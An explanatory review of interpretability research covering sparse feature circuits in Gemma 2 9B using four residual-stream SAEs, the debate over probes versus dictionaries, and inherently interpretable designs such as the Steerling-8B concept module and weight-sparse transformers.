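Researchers can train far fewer dictionaries and still keep their ability to reveal unexpected concepts. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B*, an interim report from a research training programme, tries this on Gemma 2 9B. Earlier work on circuits made of SAE features used three SAEs per layer, as in the first Gemma Scope, which would mean 126 for this model. The team used four, all on the residual stream and about ten layers apart. If every SAE takes the same compute to train, this cuts the total by a factor of about 30.

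Four can be enough because the residual stream after each layer contains everything that later layers receive. An SAE on the attention output covers only what that layer adds to the stream, but later layers also depend on what was already there.

The team also changed how it chose the features in a circuit. The usual methods estimate each feature's effect separately and keep the features that score above a cutoff, which can miss features that matter only in combination. The team instead trained switches for all the features together. Training rewarded the switches for reproducing the full model's preference for the right answer and penalised them for leaving many features on. On every task tested, this gave smaller and more accurate circuits than ranking features by their averaged gradients. One circuit with fewer than 20 features reproduced 95% of the model's preference.

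The circuits also had to work without error terms. With error terms, a worse SAE leaves more information in them, so the circuit appears to need fewer features. Without them, a poor SAE makes the circuit fail, as it should.

The most convincing result concerns short Python programs, which smaller models could not handle. Each program stores five people's ages by name, then looks one up. If the name is missing, Python prints an error message that starts with "Traceback". The circuit relied heavily on features that are active on repeated tokens. The model predicted an age if the requested name had appeared earlier and the error if it had not.

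This explanation implies a specific weakness, because a name can appear in the table without being an entry that Python can look up. To test this, the team swapped the names and ages, so that a program could look up 18 and find "Ethan", but not the reverse. Looking up "Ethan" should then cause an error, but Gemma gave a probability of 66% to "1", the first digit of an age, and only 8% to "Traceback", the first word of a Python error message. The explanation led the team to a bug that an ordinary test might have missed.

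As the report acknowledges, four SAEs show what information the model carries at four depths, but not which layer computed it or how. On the task with Mary and John, each name needs a feature in all four SAEs to pass through the model, so the circuit fills up with name features that obscure the attention heads performing the task. The SAEs could also miss a concept that the model computes and uses only between two of them. The evidence comes from four tasks with fixed sentence patterns, and nobody yet knows how many SAEs a much deeper model would need or where to put them.

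### Should practical tasks decide which methods are worth the money?

Because probes cost so little, it is unclear whether large dictionaries are still worth training. The Google DeepMind team that had trained the largest open collection of SAEs said, when announcing the second Gemma Scope, that it had "deprioritized fundamental research on tools like SAEs", although it hoped that others would find the release useful.

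The argument for judging interpretability by practical tasks is that other signs of progress are easy to misread. A dictionary can reconstruct activations accurately and have plausible labels without helping anyone predict or change what a model does. With a task such as detecting harmful requests, people can check the results and compare them with those of methods that use less compute. If a probe detects the requests as well as an SAE does, the SAE's extra compute did not improve results on that task.

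The argument for continuing to seek fuller explanations is based on the limits of probes. Lindsey and colleagues argue that the mechanisms inside language models are often surprising and hard to guess, so researchers need a way to look at a model without first deciding what they expect to find. They also point out that knowing what a model represents is not enough to explain how it computes an answer. A probe could have confirmed that Gemma represents the repeated names in the Python task, but only if someone had first suspected that repetition was the model's rule.

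The disagreement is partly about how to divide effort. Lindsey and colleagues also want the field to spend more time using existing tools to gain practical insights, because they think these tools are good enough for many important questions. They see probes and dictionaries as complementary, since researchers can use dictionaries to generate hypotheses and targeted experiments to test them.

Practical tasks are a good way to choose between methods when the researcher already knows the problem. They can be unfair to exploratory methods, because a detection task with labelled examples gives the probe the information that an SAE is supposed to discover. A fairer test would be to hide an unusual behaviour in a model and compare how often teams with different tools find it, and at what cost. If teams with SAEs did no better than teams that only talked to the model, that would be a strong reason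 to stop paying for SAEs.

### Models built to be interpretable

All these methods try to explain a model after training. A developer could instead build the explanation into the training. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) presents Steerling-8B, an open attempt by the company Guide Labs to make a competitive language model this way. Guide Labs trained the 8-billion-parameter model on 1.35 trillion tokens, which by the 6ND rule took about 6.5 × 10²² FLOPs, a fifth as much as GPT-3. Steerling-8B is a *diffusion* language model, which learns to fill in hidden tokens and can work on several in a block at once.

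The approach needs text with labelled concepts, and too little of it existed. The team therefore built a system that collected hundreds of millions of tags from millions of documents and merged them into over 33,000 concepts. A model trained on these labels then annotated more than a trillion tokens.

Steerling has an extra module between its last layer and the unembedding matrix. In outline, the module writes the final vector h as a sum of three parts,

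h = k + u + r,

where k is the contribution of the labelled concepts, u that of concepts without labels, and r whatever is left over. A token's logit is the dot product of h with that token's row w of the unembedding matrix, so

logit = w·k + w·u + w·r.

The first term is a sum over the labelled concepts, so it gives each concept's direct contribution to the logit exactly, without the approximation an SAE involves. A user can strengthen or weaken a concept by changing its term. The explanation is useful only if u and r are small, so training favours predictions that use the labelled concepts.

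To measure the penalty for using the module, Madsen and colleagues trained diffusion models and ordinary next-token models of various sizes with and without it, over a thousandfold range of compute. The module shifted the exponents of the scaling laws by a small amount that was fixed for each type of model, and they conclude that the penalty for interpretability does not grow with scale. This conclusion is safest within the range they tested, because a constant shift in an exponent can still produce a widening gap at much larger amounts of compute. Their measures of interpretability improved with more compute. For example, larger models predicted the labelled concepts more accurately and relied less on the leftover part r.

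The module makes up 4% of Steerling's parameters. If the number of concepts stays fixed, the module grows in proportion to the model's width d, while the whole model grows roughly as d³. The module's share would then fall to 1% at around 64 billion parameters. But a more capable model may well use more concepts. The developer would then have to enlarge the module or accept that more of the prediction goes through unlabelled parts. The 4% also doesn't include the work of creating and applying the labels.

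On standard benchmarks, Steerling comes within about 10% of the average score of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. This is respectable, but it doesn't isolate how interpretability affects performance, because the other models also had different data and in some cases a different design. The paired experiments with and without the module are much better evidence of that effect.

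Steerling's explanations also cover only part of the computation. They show exactly how concepts combine to produce a token, but not how the ordinary stack of transformer layers produces those concepts. Finding out how those layers classified a text as being about medicine would still require patching, transcoders or some other method.

In 2025, OpenAI tried a different constraint with *weight-sparse transformers*. Their training forces most of the parameters to be zero, so each neuron connects to only a few others, and researchers can trace simple behaviours through small circuits. This makes the layers themselves easier to follow, which Steerling does not attempt. But a model with fewer connections is less capable at the same size, and GPUs are inefficient at computing with matrices that are mostly scattered zeros. OpenAI's sparse models are also tiny compared with those in commercial use.

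Neither approach explains the models already in use. Steerling's concepts describe Steerling, and a different model trained on the same text may compute the same answer in another way. To get these benefits for its chatbot, a company would have to train a new model, label its data or accept the sparsity, and persuade customers to switch. Until then, anyone who needs to know why an existing model gave a particular answer has to study that model's activations.
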